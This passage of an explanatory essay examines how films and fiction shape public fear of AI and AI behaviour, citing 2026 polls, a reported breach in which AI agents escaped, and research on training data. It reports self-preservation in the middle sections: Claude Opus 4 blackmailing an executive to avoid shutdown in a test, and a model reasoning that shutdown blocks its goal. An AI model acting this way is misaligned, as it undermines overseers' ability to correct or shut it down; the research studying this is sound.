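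Part of the shift against AI also happened before the Hugging Face breach. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the breach, it was 53%. Quinnipiac's published comparison with March covers only daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction.

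Films could still affect how people understand such events. In a 2021 experiment by some of Brewer's collaborators, alarming text seemed to give pictures of Skynet more influence, and news of a real breach might do the same. Someone who had half forgotten Skynet might read that AI agents have escaped, remember the film, and react more strongly than someone who had never heard of it. In that case, a decades-old film could contribute to a sudden rise in worry, but only after something real had happened.

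National polls can't test this, because nearly every American knows the film. Researchers would have needed to ask the same people about AI before and after July 2026 and compare those who had seen many films about hostile machines with those who had seen few, which nobody seems to have done. The Associated Press article used *The Terminator* to explain the breach, and the Quinnipiac results suggest that many Americans were more worried about what people would do with AI.

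### Whether fiction taught AI models to misbehave

In May 2026 Anthropic made a claim about how fiction affects AI models, rather than the public. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, including stories about evil machines. In one test, Claude Opus 4 read the emails of an invented company and discovered that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. It blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company wrote on X that it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*). The technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), names science fiction as the most likely source of the model's expectations about how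 an AI behaves.

There is some evidence for this. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a typical AI character instead of itself. When they trained models on new stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Claude should follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra text about misbehaving AI raised the share of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

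But good stories can improve a model even if bad stories did not cause the problem, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test the effect of removing evil machines from the training text. The six-point rise in *Alignment Pretraining* is small, and the researchers varied writing about AI in general, not just fiction. Kutasov and colleagues attributed much of the problem to gaps in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. One blackmailing model also reasoned, like Russell's coffee robot, that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. A model could reason this way without having read any science fiction. Some news outlets left out the uncertainty. Leistner (2026) reported the claim for Euronews under the headline *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, which omitted "most likely". Silicon Canals, another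 news site, presented science fiction as a proven cause and published a correction on 3 October 2026.
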